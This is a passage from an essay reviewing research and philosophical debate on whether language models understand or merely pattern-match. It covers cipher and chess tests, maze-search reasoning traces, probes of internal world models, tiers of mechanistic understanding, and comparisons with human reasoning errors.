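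One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. Some messages were likely sentences, taken from a news service. The researchers made unlikely ones by replacing some words with improbable alternatives and then shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the unlikely ones, although the decoding procedure is the same for both. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. When swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the corresponding scores were 83% and 2%. When counting the words in a list, several models were most accurate if the count was a multiple of ten, and these are the numbers people write most often.

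McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every output except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. A network's estimate of the first factor is never perfect, so the second factor biases its output towards ordinary English. In one coded message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose the network's estimate of the first factor was 6 times as high for "chanted" as for "changed", but "changed" was 20 times as likely in that sentence. The product of the two factors would then be more than three times as high for "changed".

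This pattern alone is weak evidence for shortcuts. A system would also show it if it applied the general rule with a little noise and relied on likelihood when the result was unclear, as people do when they read bad handwriting. A model also probably needs something close to the right letter mapping to decode 13% of scrambled sentences.

The results for different shifts are stronger evidence for this view. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13 places. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and less than 3% on each of the other 22. Anyone who knows the general rule can undo a shift of 12 as easily as a shift of 13. When given a message about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

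McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. They also had the models answer without writing out their steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on these ciphers with the steps written out, and attributed its performance to a mixture of probability, memorisation and noisy reasoning. GPT-4 also scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. This suggests that GPT-4 could carry out the shift itself, and that something about doing it with letters got in the way.

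The follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was further trained to work through problems in writing before answering. The model did about as well on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 99.9% at making acronyms from the second letters of words, and 100% with first letters. But when the sorting task was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

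Failure on rare versions of a task, a sign of narrow shortcuts, had largely disappeared in o1, but the sensitivity to likelihood remained. I'd expect roughly this from a model that applies a general procedure imperfectly. The version of o1 tested dates from September 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

### What the critics think is missing

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, contrast correlations with concepts. By concepts they mean internal mental models of things, situations, events and oneself, which include knowledge of what causes what. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, while Newton derived their motions from gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding tends towards models like Newton's, which are compact and causal and need little data. In their view, the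 language models of 2022 had instead learned enormous numbers of correlations.

The main example used to support this view is BERT, a Google language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each question gave an argument and two statements, and the task was to choose the statement consistent with the argument. Researchers found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the answer. When they altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

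Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that many such clues remain undiscovered, and that any test might contain enough of them for a very large model to score almost perfectly. This may be true, but a sceptic could use it to dismiss any test result. Mitchell and Krakauer don't go that far, and ask whether correlations on this scale might at some point become equivalent to human understanding, or amount to a new kind of understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call them shortcuts.

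The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is less open to that possibility. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. A video game has one because it tracks where each character is and what they are carrying. Marcus complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it has learned about a given person, or to the procedure that updates that information.

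Marcus's main evidence is chess. Openings are so standardised that a program can produce good moves from statistics alone. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and language models often lose track and play illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a game that a reader sent him, it made a queen do so. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. A post from July 2026, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, reports that the newest models still make some illegal moves on a test called ChessBench, though the post relies on a summary written by a chatbot.

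These failures show that a model can state a rule without reliably following it, but not that it has no representation of the board. People who play blindfold chess also lose track of pieces, and we'd say their picture of the board was faulty, not that they had none. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* argues more broadly that human world models may also be messy patterns of thought that approximate a formal model when they work well. The lack of an explicit database is weak evidence too, because a world model could be spread across a network's activations. Marcus mentions one possible exception, the evidence of a board representation in the Othello network.

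### Written reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out pages of steps before they answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks these steps mislead people, although they seem to offer a better kind of evidence. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the steps need not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Developers typically reward a model for correct answers and ignore the steps. The model has also learned from a lot of human writing, so its steps will sound like human reasoning whether or not they play the same role in reaching the answer.

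Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In the first network's training examples, a record of a standard search algorithm, A*, came before each route. The record listed the squares the algorithm considered and the order in which it dealt with them. For a second network, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze. A third network got only the mazes and routes.

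| Training examples | Correct routes on new mazes | Correct routes that followed a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped search records | 83.3% | 0% |

The network trained on irrelevant records did slightly better than the one trained on correct records. After further training that rewarded only correct routes, it reached 99.5%, but its written steps were still never valid. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that such steps work as a learned addition to the prompt, which makes a good answer more likely but needn't mean anything to a reader.

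The experiment shows that plausible steps aren't proof of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the network relied on shortcuts. The network found routes through mazes it had never seen, so it must have worked them out somehow, though its written steps don't reveal how. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some steps may be interpretable, and deny only that users can count on them to be.

On other tasks, the written steps do carry part of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models did almost as well when the researchers kept only the numbers and symbols in the steps, which suggests that the steps mainly serve to store intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises the idea, treating the steps as the means by which a process continues from one token to the next. It warns that their meaning as English may not explain that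 process. Both accounts agree with Kambhampati that the prose is a poor guide to the computation. They differ from his speculation by describing a network that calculates in stages, storing partial results and using them later.

### What would count against the view

If a network relies on shortcuts, its accuracy should drop when a problem changes in ways that are irrelevant to the general rule, and it should drop more the less the problem resembles the training data. A network that has learned the rule should stay accurate, apart from occasional errors.

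The maze networks allow a fair test because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. The network that learned from correct records was trained only on mazes without loops. It scored 83.2% on loopless mazes from a different generator, 54.0% on loopless mazes with unusually long corridors, and zero on cave-like mazes with loops, although A* works on all three kinds. A maze without loops has only one route between any two squares, so the network may have learned a method that depends on this.

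A longer search also gives a network more chances to slip, so a decline on longer problems isn't enough to show that it has failed to learn the rule. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another network on mazes whose search records were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Suppose that it made a fatal slip at each token with the same small probability ε, so that its accuracy on a record of length L was (1 − ε)ᴸ. Fitting ε to its score on familiar lengths gives rough predictions for the others:

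| Length of search record (tokens) | Correct routes | Predicted from a constant rate of slips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | over 80% |
| 1,000–3,500 (familiar) | 67.8% | used for the fit |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | about 52% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | about 47% |

The network did worse than predicted on both shorter and longer problems. This supports the interpolation view for this network, although part of the decline on long problems could come from difficulty handling sequence positions that did not occur in training.

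The evidence is less clear for the largest models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study by Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. It also reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have a weakness behind a well-known set of failures that Apple researchers published in 2025.

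A solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, so this success rules out the possibility that the model retrieved the whole answer. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks a model absorbs so many examples of what steps look like that it can combine steps into a plausible result. But if this process can also produce a correct proof that no mathematician had found, the hypothesis will fit any result unless it rules out something else. Kambhampati does expect reasoning models to have an "inference horizon", a number of steps beyond which they fail because they have mostly learned examples and not the underlying algorithm. It would be strong evidence against his view if a model kept applying a procedure correctly far beyond the lengths it had trained on, including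 to rare versions of the task. So would finding a circuit that carried out the general rule and accounted for most of the model's answers.

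## The view that learned internal models are a kind of understanding

Some researchers think that networks already contain circuits of this kind, and that a network which has one understands something. Like the case for shortcuts, their argument starts from the fact that training rewards whatever predicts well. If the data are varied enough, they say, one of the best ways to predict them is to recover the process that produced them. Researchers who looked inside certain networks found that this had happened. Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, also take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, which is roughly what an internal model provides.

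### From prediction to modelling

The argument that prediction leads to modelling depends on the limits of memory. Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most language models can store only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to compress the information somehow, for example by modelling it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, where a system that represents some physics can predict the next word more easily.

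A toy case shows how much a network can save. For *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), researchers in Leipzig trained small transformers to predict the steps of a walker on a square grid. In the simplest version, the walker moves at random but must be back at its starting point after exactly 20 steps. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible sequences of seven steps, but they lead to only 64 different squares, and how the walker got to a square makes no difference to what it does next. If it is x squares to the right of the start and y squares above it, with τ steps left, then

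P(next step is right) = ¼ × (1 − (x + y)/τ) × (1 − (x − y)/τ)

For a step to the left, both minus signs in front of the fractions become plus signs. So a walker three squares to the right of the start with 13 steps left goes left with probability 38% and right with probability 15%. A network that tracks position and time can use one short formula instead of thousands of separate cases.

The transformers made the best possible predictions. Just after the attention step, a linear probe could read the time and the position from their activations. The position took the form x/t and y/t, where t is the number of steps so far. These are the averages of the walker's past moves, which attention can easily compute because it takes weighted averages. The researchers also trained networks on a walker with two possible endpoints and on one that had to avoid obstacles, and found almost the same map in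 all of them.

### Which hidden variables?

Compression forces a network to use some hidden variables that correlate with the process behind the data, but a person might not recognise them. Ptolemy's circles were hidden variables that predicted the planets well without corresponding to anything in the sky. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz raise this objection themselves in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, although they defend the internal-model view. They point out that a network learns a distinction only if it improves the network's predictions, and that many of the resulting features won't match any human concept.

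The grid-walker experiments support this. Predicting only the next step takes less information than identifying the walker's position. With the obstacles in place, for instance, the walker could move only up or down from three squares, with the same probabilities at each, although one of the three was its destination. Near the output, the transformers' activations were closer to a short summary of the next-step probabilities than to a map. The researchers also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running state. These predicted equally well and must have tracked the same information, but they did not represent the position in a separate stage. The clear map in the transformers therefore came partly from their architecture.

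A resemblance between a network's activations and the world isn't enough either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that networks with different designs can have similarly arranged representations without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

The argument from prediction gives a reason to look for internal models, and some reason to expect them, but it can't show that a particular network has a particular model. That takes probes and interventions, case by case, and the results so far are mixed. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* describes a study that found the distinction people make between improbable and impossible events in language models with more than 2 billion parameters. When about half of the people asked called an event impossible and half called it merely improbable, the models were split in roughly the same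 way. But Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that models which learn that A is B can fail to infer that B is A, an inference that a person who had modelled the fact would be unlikely to miss.

### The redescription fallacy

Some critics would reject the argument because of the training objective, without examining any network. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises a chatbot for more than prediction. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

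The confusion about objectives matters more here, since it also affects arguments about networks that had no post-training, such as those trained on games. These networks only predict tokens in the sense that a chess player only moves pieces, which doesn't rule out that the player may also be planning an attack. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that a simple training objective can give rise to complicated subsidiary goals.

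Linguists have a similar dispute. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky argued that statistics about which words follow others could not distinguish a grammatical but nonsensical sentence from an ungrammatical jumble. Some linguists infer that language models, which also learn from strings of words, cannot represent grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this inference the "String Statistics Strawman". They object that, by the same reasoning, children who learn a language from sounds could represent only sounds.

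Futrell and Mahowald also argue that current models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". Part of their evidence comes from how models learn to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim is asleep" into a question, a speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner using the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" would say "Can the dog that swim is asleep?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order, like this one. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald give more weight to probes and interventions, which researchers have used to find representations of grammatical structure that carry over from one language to another.

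This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a model more than shallow cues. However, Futrell and Mahowald accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Their evidence is also mostly about grammar. As Millière and Buckner note, a network could represent the structure of sentences without representing anything the sentences are about.

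### Representations without beliefs

Philosophers disagree about when an internal state represents something in the world, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the leading theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the state of a game from activations |
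| These states affect behaviour | Editing them changes the output as expected |
| The system reasons with them in familiar ways | Networks generalise to new cases, including Othello positions that no legal game could reach |
| Relations among the states mirror relations in the world | Models can extend colour and direction terms from a few examples |
| A process of selection shaped them | Training keeps the settings that reduce error |

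Patel and Pavlick tested how GPT-3, a model trained only on text, handled colour. After seeing examples that paired the names of reddish colours with their RGB values, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, GPT-3 could match the names of blue colours with their values. In a similar test, it learned to describe where a 1 lay in a grid of 0s, even when the researchers rotated the grid so that the correct answers no longer matched ordinary usage. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other and how directions do, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to RGB values and grid positions. This fits the lesson of the octopus story, that text can convey how things are related but not which things they are.

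The selection condition is the most doubtful. Many philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. Millière and Buckner observe that next-token prediction selects states for their usefulness in predicting text, which seems to have nothing to do with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means to predicting text. This limited point seems right. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, even though natural selection favoured them because they kept animals alive.

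Mollo and Millière look for the function in post-training instead, when people reward accurate answers. Søgaard objects that post-training might happen to leave a network unchanged. Two networks would then be identical, but only one would have states that refer to things in the world. Anyone who thinks function depends on history has to accept some results like this.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether a language model has beliefs and desires as a separate question, which they leave open. On most theories, beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. To want something is, roughly, to tend to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. But a small change in the prompt can change a language model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to attribute any steady goal to the model. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with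 its own goals, or perhaps all the varied behaviour serves one goal, such as pleasing the user. Agents that write software are better candidates, since they break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and in the systems that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, each session starts with no memory of the last.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to settle whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions, and that researchers should base such claims on behaviour. This is reasonable if beliefs are partly dispositions to act. It applies less to claims about internal models, because a network can track the state of an Othello board without having a desire to win.

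### Three tiers of understanding

It takes a further argument to show that a network that represents its task also understands it. Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, shared by many epistemologists, that understanding involves grasping connections. Wittgenstein described it as "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. A student who has memorised every date in a history book may still not understand the period. On this view, understanding also helps a person deal with new situations and work out what would have happened if things had been different. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own mechanism.

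**Conceptual understanding** connects the many appearances of a single thing, and networks do this through features. Texts refer to the same thing in different words and languages, and a network predicts better if it treats these references alike. For example, one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Context helps determine which features become active. When a model processes the word "bank", attention heads can bring in information from "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text. The other part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then combines this information into something closer to "riverbank".

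**State-of-the-world understanding** consists of factual connections between features. Beckmann and Queloz locate most factual knowledge in the MLPs, whose weights can link one feature to another. In a simplified picture, when the "Marie Curie" feature is strongly active, it activates the "physicist" feature through a large weight. Because the link starts from a feature and not from a particular string of words, any description that activates "Marie Curie" can trigger it. This knowledge stays fixed after training. In the dynamic form of state-of-the-world understanding, the network updates its representation as the situation changes, as the Othello network does after each move.

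**Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. Its mechanism is a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs. A simple circuit called an induction head continues repeated sequences. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" then appears again. One attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". At the second "Michael", another head finds the marked word and raises the probability of "Jordan". This works for any pair of words, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it connects no facts. Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where counting past the end starts again from zero. The network first memorised its training examples and later switched to a general method.

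The three tiers make the claim of understanding much easier to test, since each predicts a mechanism that researchers can look for, but they don't prove that the mechanisms amount to understanding. Searle would say a circuit understands nothing, and others think understanding a rule includes being able to explain why it holds. Beckmann and Queloz have shown that language models have much of what one respectable theory of understanding requires.

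Beckmann and Queloz also limit the claim by distinguishing crystallised from fluid understanding. A circuit formed in training is crystallised, meaning that the network can use the circuit but no longer changes it. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle during use, such as working out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples. They think language models are weaker at this. Their judgement may be out of date, because a reasoning model has since solved an open problem in mathematics.

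Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, explains why evidence for crystallised understanding can't establish the fluid kind. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so that both can work out routes nobody has asked about before. If both then receive reports of a different set of passages, covering all 15 possible connections between the places, one might draw a new map while the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the original map could have revealed this difference. A trained network's map was made by training, which is over by the time researchers start their experiments. Wu leaves open whether trained networks can make new maps, but concludes that researchers have to test for it separately.

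### Shortcuts beside the rules

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" in which general circuits work on a problem alongside memorised text and crude heuristics, rather than replacing them. These mechanisms may help one another or compete, and their combined effect determines the answer. For example, Claude uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other responds to the name and promotes basketball.

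Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by measuring how much a model's average error rose when they slightly changed different parts of its weights. The average rises sharply when many inputs rely on the changed part and barely moves when only a few do. Removing the rarely used parts stopped much of the model's word-for-word recitation but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

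The removal also damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions from memory. This is awkward for the second tier, because Beckmann and Queloz count this kind of recall, such as remembering that Marie Curie was a physicist, as static understanding of the world. By this measure, such knowledge is more like recitation than reasoning. The dynamic form, in which a network keeps track of a changing situation, is a more convincing case of understanding.

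Even when a model has a circuit for a general rule, other mechanisms can override it. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether a simple logical argument is valid, whatever the argument is about. Yet the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweighed the circuit. The model's answer alone therefore doesn't show whether it has the circuit or used it.

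People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, but we don't usually say they can't reason. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison but think people have a distinctive ability to override their heuristics and to look for a few principles that explain many facts. In language models they find only scattered signs of this control, such as features that track how confident the model is in an answer.

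## The view that pattern matching and understanding are not opposites

Some researchers reject the choice between pattern matching and understanding because of how humans reason. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that everyday human reasoning is largely pattern matching. If so, finding pattern matching in a network doesn't show that the network fails to understand. Some philosophers hold a similar position because they think coherent behaviour justifies crediting a system with beliefs and understanding, whatever mechanism produces it.

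### Logic puzzles

Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people struggle to separate the form of a problem from its content. In a well-known puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

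The puzzle becomes much easier if each card stands for a person in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. When the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic hasn't changed. In one study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

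Beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. When people are told that all students read and that some readers write essays, they often accept that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, they are much less likely to accept that some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, since the readers in question might not include any students. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

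Lampinen and colleagues looked for these "content effects" in GPT-3.5 and several Google models. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training, and gave the same problems to people. Both groups did well on simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. On the card puzzle, people did not do significantly better than chance overall, although those who took longer did somewhat better, mainly on the realistic versions. The models were generally more accurate than people on this puzzle, but were more affected by its content.

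These results weaken a common argument for the shortcut view, that a model isn't reasoning if its accuracy drops on an unfamiliar version of a problem. By that standard, most people wouldn't be reasoning either. But the results don't show that people and models lack a general rule. Millière and Buckner suggest that associations may help or hinder rule-based inference, as seems to happen when world knowledge overrides a language model's general circuit for judging arguments.

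### Everyday causes and effects

Logic puzzles are unusual problems, and people might still use proper models of the world when they think about ordinary objects. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this with 142 people and 46 language models. They wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a gap and two possible ways to fill it. In some, the gap was the outcome. For example, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Other scenarios gave the outcome and left out part of what led to it.

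People chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy depended on details that should have made no difference. Nearly everyone could say what happens to soup on the stove, but if the soup was on the table, people and models often failed to say that it would get colder. People did well on the reverse question, when they were told that the soup got colder and had to say where it had been. People and models also wrongly answered that a wagon would move if someone sitting inside pushed on it.

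| What the question was about | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| An action that changes an object's state | 92% |
| An action that leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% |
| Compass direction of a distant place, such as a city | 64% |
| Compass direction of a nearby object, such as a painting | 58% |
| Whether a distant place is in front, behind or to one side | 75% |
| Whether a nearby object is in front, behind or to one side | 67% |

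The compass questions are the most informative. Whether Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north after Ali turns around, so someone using a general model of direction should find the two cases equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene, in which north and south are fixed features of the world, while "painting" may bring to mind an indoor scene such as a museum, where people are unlikely to think in compass directions.

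Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, matched people best. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and compared people's accuracy on each group with how strongly the model favoured the right answers. The correlation was 0.89. Models in general also resembled people on individual questions within these groups, though more loosely. This resemblance remained after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were and how probable the text was under an older language model.

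Many of the human errors could have been careless, so the researchers tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time nearly fourfold. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

In another set of questions, only the objects changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew when it was on the table instead.

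It is unlikely that almost everyone misunderstands how stew cools. People normally assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, so they may take the sentence about the stove to mean that Ali is heating the stew. People are less likely to heat coffee this way. On this reading, the answers reflect a sensible guess about what Ali is doing rather than a failure to understand heat. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. The ambiguity matters less for the painting, which stays to the north whatever Ali intends.

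### Which parts of the network produce the resemblance

Similar errors don't establish a similar mechanism, so Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, which they sometimes call "neurons". They wanted to know which heads responded to the structure of a scenario and which to its irrelevant content.

For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". They wrote three more that changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They then ran the original question but replaced the activations of one head with those it had produced for another version. The effect of the replacement was

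Δ = (S₊ − S₋) before the replacement − (S₊ − S₋) after it

where S₊ and S₋ are the network's scores for the right and wrong answers. Suppose that the right answer starts 4 points ahead. If activations from the mountain version cut its lead to 1, the content effect is 3. If activations from the "south" version cut the lead only to 3.5, the structure effect is 0.5. The researchers averaged these effects over all the questions and ranked the heads by the difference between the two. The head in this example would count as content-sensitive.

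They found heads of both kinds. But the activations of content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better, and when the researchers switched these heads off, Gemma's resemblance to people fell quickly. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads. The results were similar across the 15 models where they tried this. They conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

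The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is fairly good, but part of the result was almost guaranteed. A head that ignores content gives the same output for coffee and stew, so it can't explain why a model treats them differently. Content-sensitive heads were therefore bound to explain most of the resemblance on questions that differ only in content. The main set of questions is a fairer test because the structure varies too. Even there, the researchers mainly measured what makes a model err like a person, which may not be what makes it answer correctly. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off structure-sensitive ones, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

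The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above people, but their answers resembled people's less closely. The model whose answers most resembled people's, Gemma 4 12B, scored only 61%, so resembling people was not a sign of reasoning well on this test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people more often got wrong, so those questions may have been harder for it too, even though it usually answered them correctly.

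Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internal workings of these two models. They suspect that the models have learned to pick out more suitable patterns for each task, and don't have more abstract representations. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that the models learned a more general rule, which would reduce human-like errors too.

### How much pattern matching can do

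Studdiford and Lupyan use "pattern matching" more broadly than critics of language models usually use "pattern completion." The patterns can have any degree of abstraction and can include general knowledge about how things behave. In their view, pattern matching differs from using an abstract model because the whole situation prompts the response, so changing an irrelevant detail can change the answer.

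In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) show how powerful such a process can be. They replaced most of the content words in a text with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". They then asked language models to translate the result into ordinary English. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair".

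Some of the texts were too new to be in the training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used one of them, an American football report, on the day it appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sport, apparently helped by the numbers 88 and 884, and correctly translated a passage about a player's receptions and yards. Another text was a Reddit question about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3's translation correctly described somebody worried about a food from a grocery shop, but got many details wrong. When the researchers changed one invented word back to "Netherlands", the translation was nearly right, but it had beef instead of pork.

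Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "not an alternative to 'real' intelligence, but rather a key ingredient". The translations suggest that it can be a powerful one. No stored sentence contains "dwushed", so the models must have used grammar and knowledge of the subject together. But Gemini changed the football report's description of the player's seven years from "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth", producing a typical sports report that differed from the original on an important point. McCoy and colleagues found a similar tendency towards likely text when GPT-4 decoded ciphers.

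### Shared errors and deliberate checking

Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. When two students give the same odd wrong answers in an exam, a teacher usually suspects that one copied from the other, not that they think alike. Language models learn from what people write, so they may reproduce the results of human thinking without sharing its mechanism. The controls for common word sequences make crude copying a less likely explanation, but a large model can learn much subtler regularities than those controls measure.

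People might also have a general model but apply it imperfectly because they lack time, memory or attention. Studdiford and Lupyan mention this explanation but prefer their own. Their interventions can't show which is right, because they intervened on networks and not on human brains.

People can also check their own work against a rule. Lupyan found in earlier research that people who can say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. Some who answer correctly still call it "less even" than 400. But anyone who checks the last digit can see that 798 is even, and no less even than 400. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can notice such mistakes, and they don't deny that people can use abstract models.

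They think pattern matching suits most everyday problems, where the outcome depends on many particulars. For logic and arithmetic, where content is irrelevant, people rely heavily on training and on aids such as diagrams and written procedures. This account is plausible, but it leaves an important role for rules. A child doing long addition may remember that 7 + 8 is 15, but then writes the 5 and carries the 1 because the procedure requires it, whatever the other digits are. Each step can be a remembered pattern, while the rule determines how the steps fit together.

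Finding pattern matching in a network therefore doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. It would be more informative to learn whether the network also has something that does the job of the procedure and corrects the errors that the patterns produce.

### Judging minds by their behaviour

The philosophical version of the position rests on interpretationism, a theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't depend on how people think. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the theory in different forms. On this theory, a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as rational and as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett as writing that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

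*AI Wellbeing* describes an artificial agent that organises a Valentine's Day party. The agent has many conversations during the day, and little connects them unless we suppose it wants the party to happen. For an interpretationist, this is the right kind of reason to say the agent has that desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even partial confidence in interpretationism should make us somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions, since such states would help explain how models can name new things.

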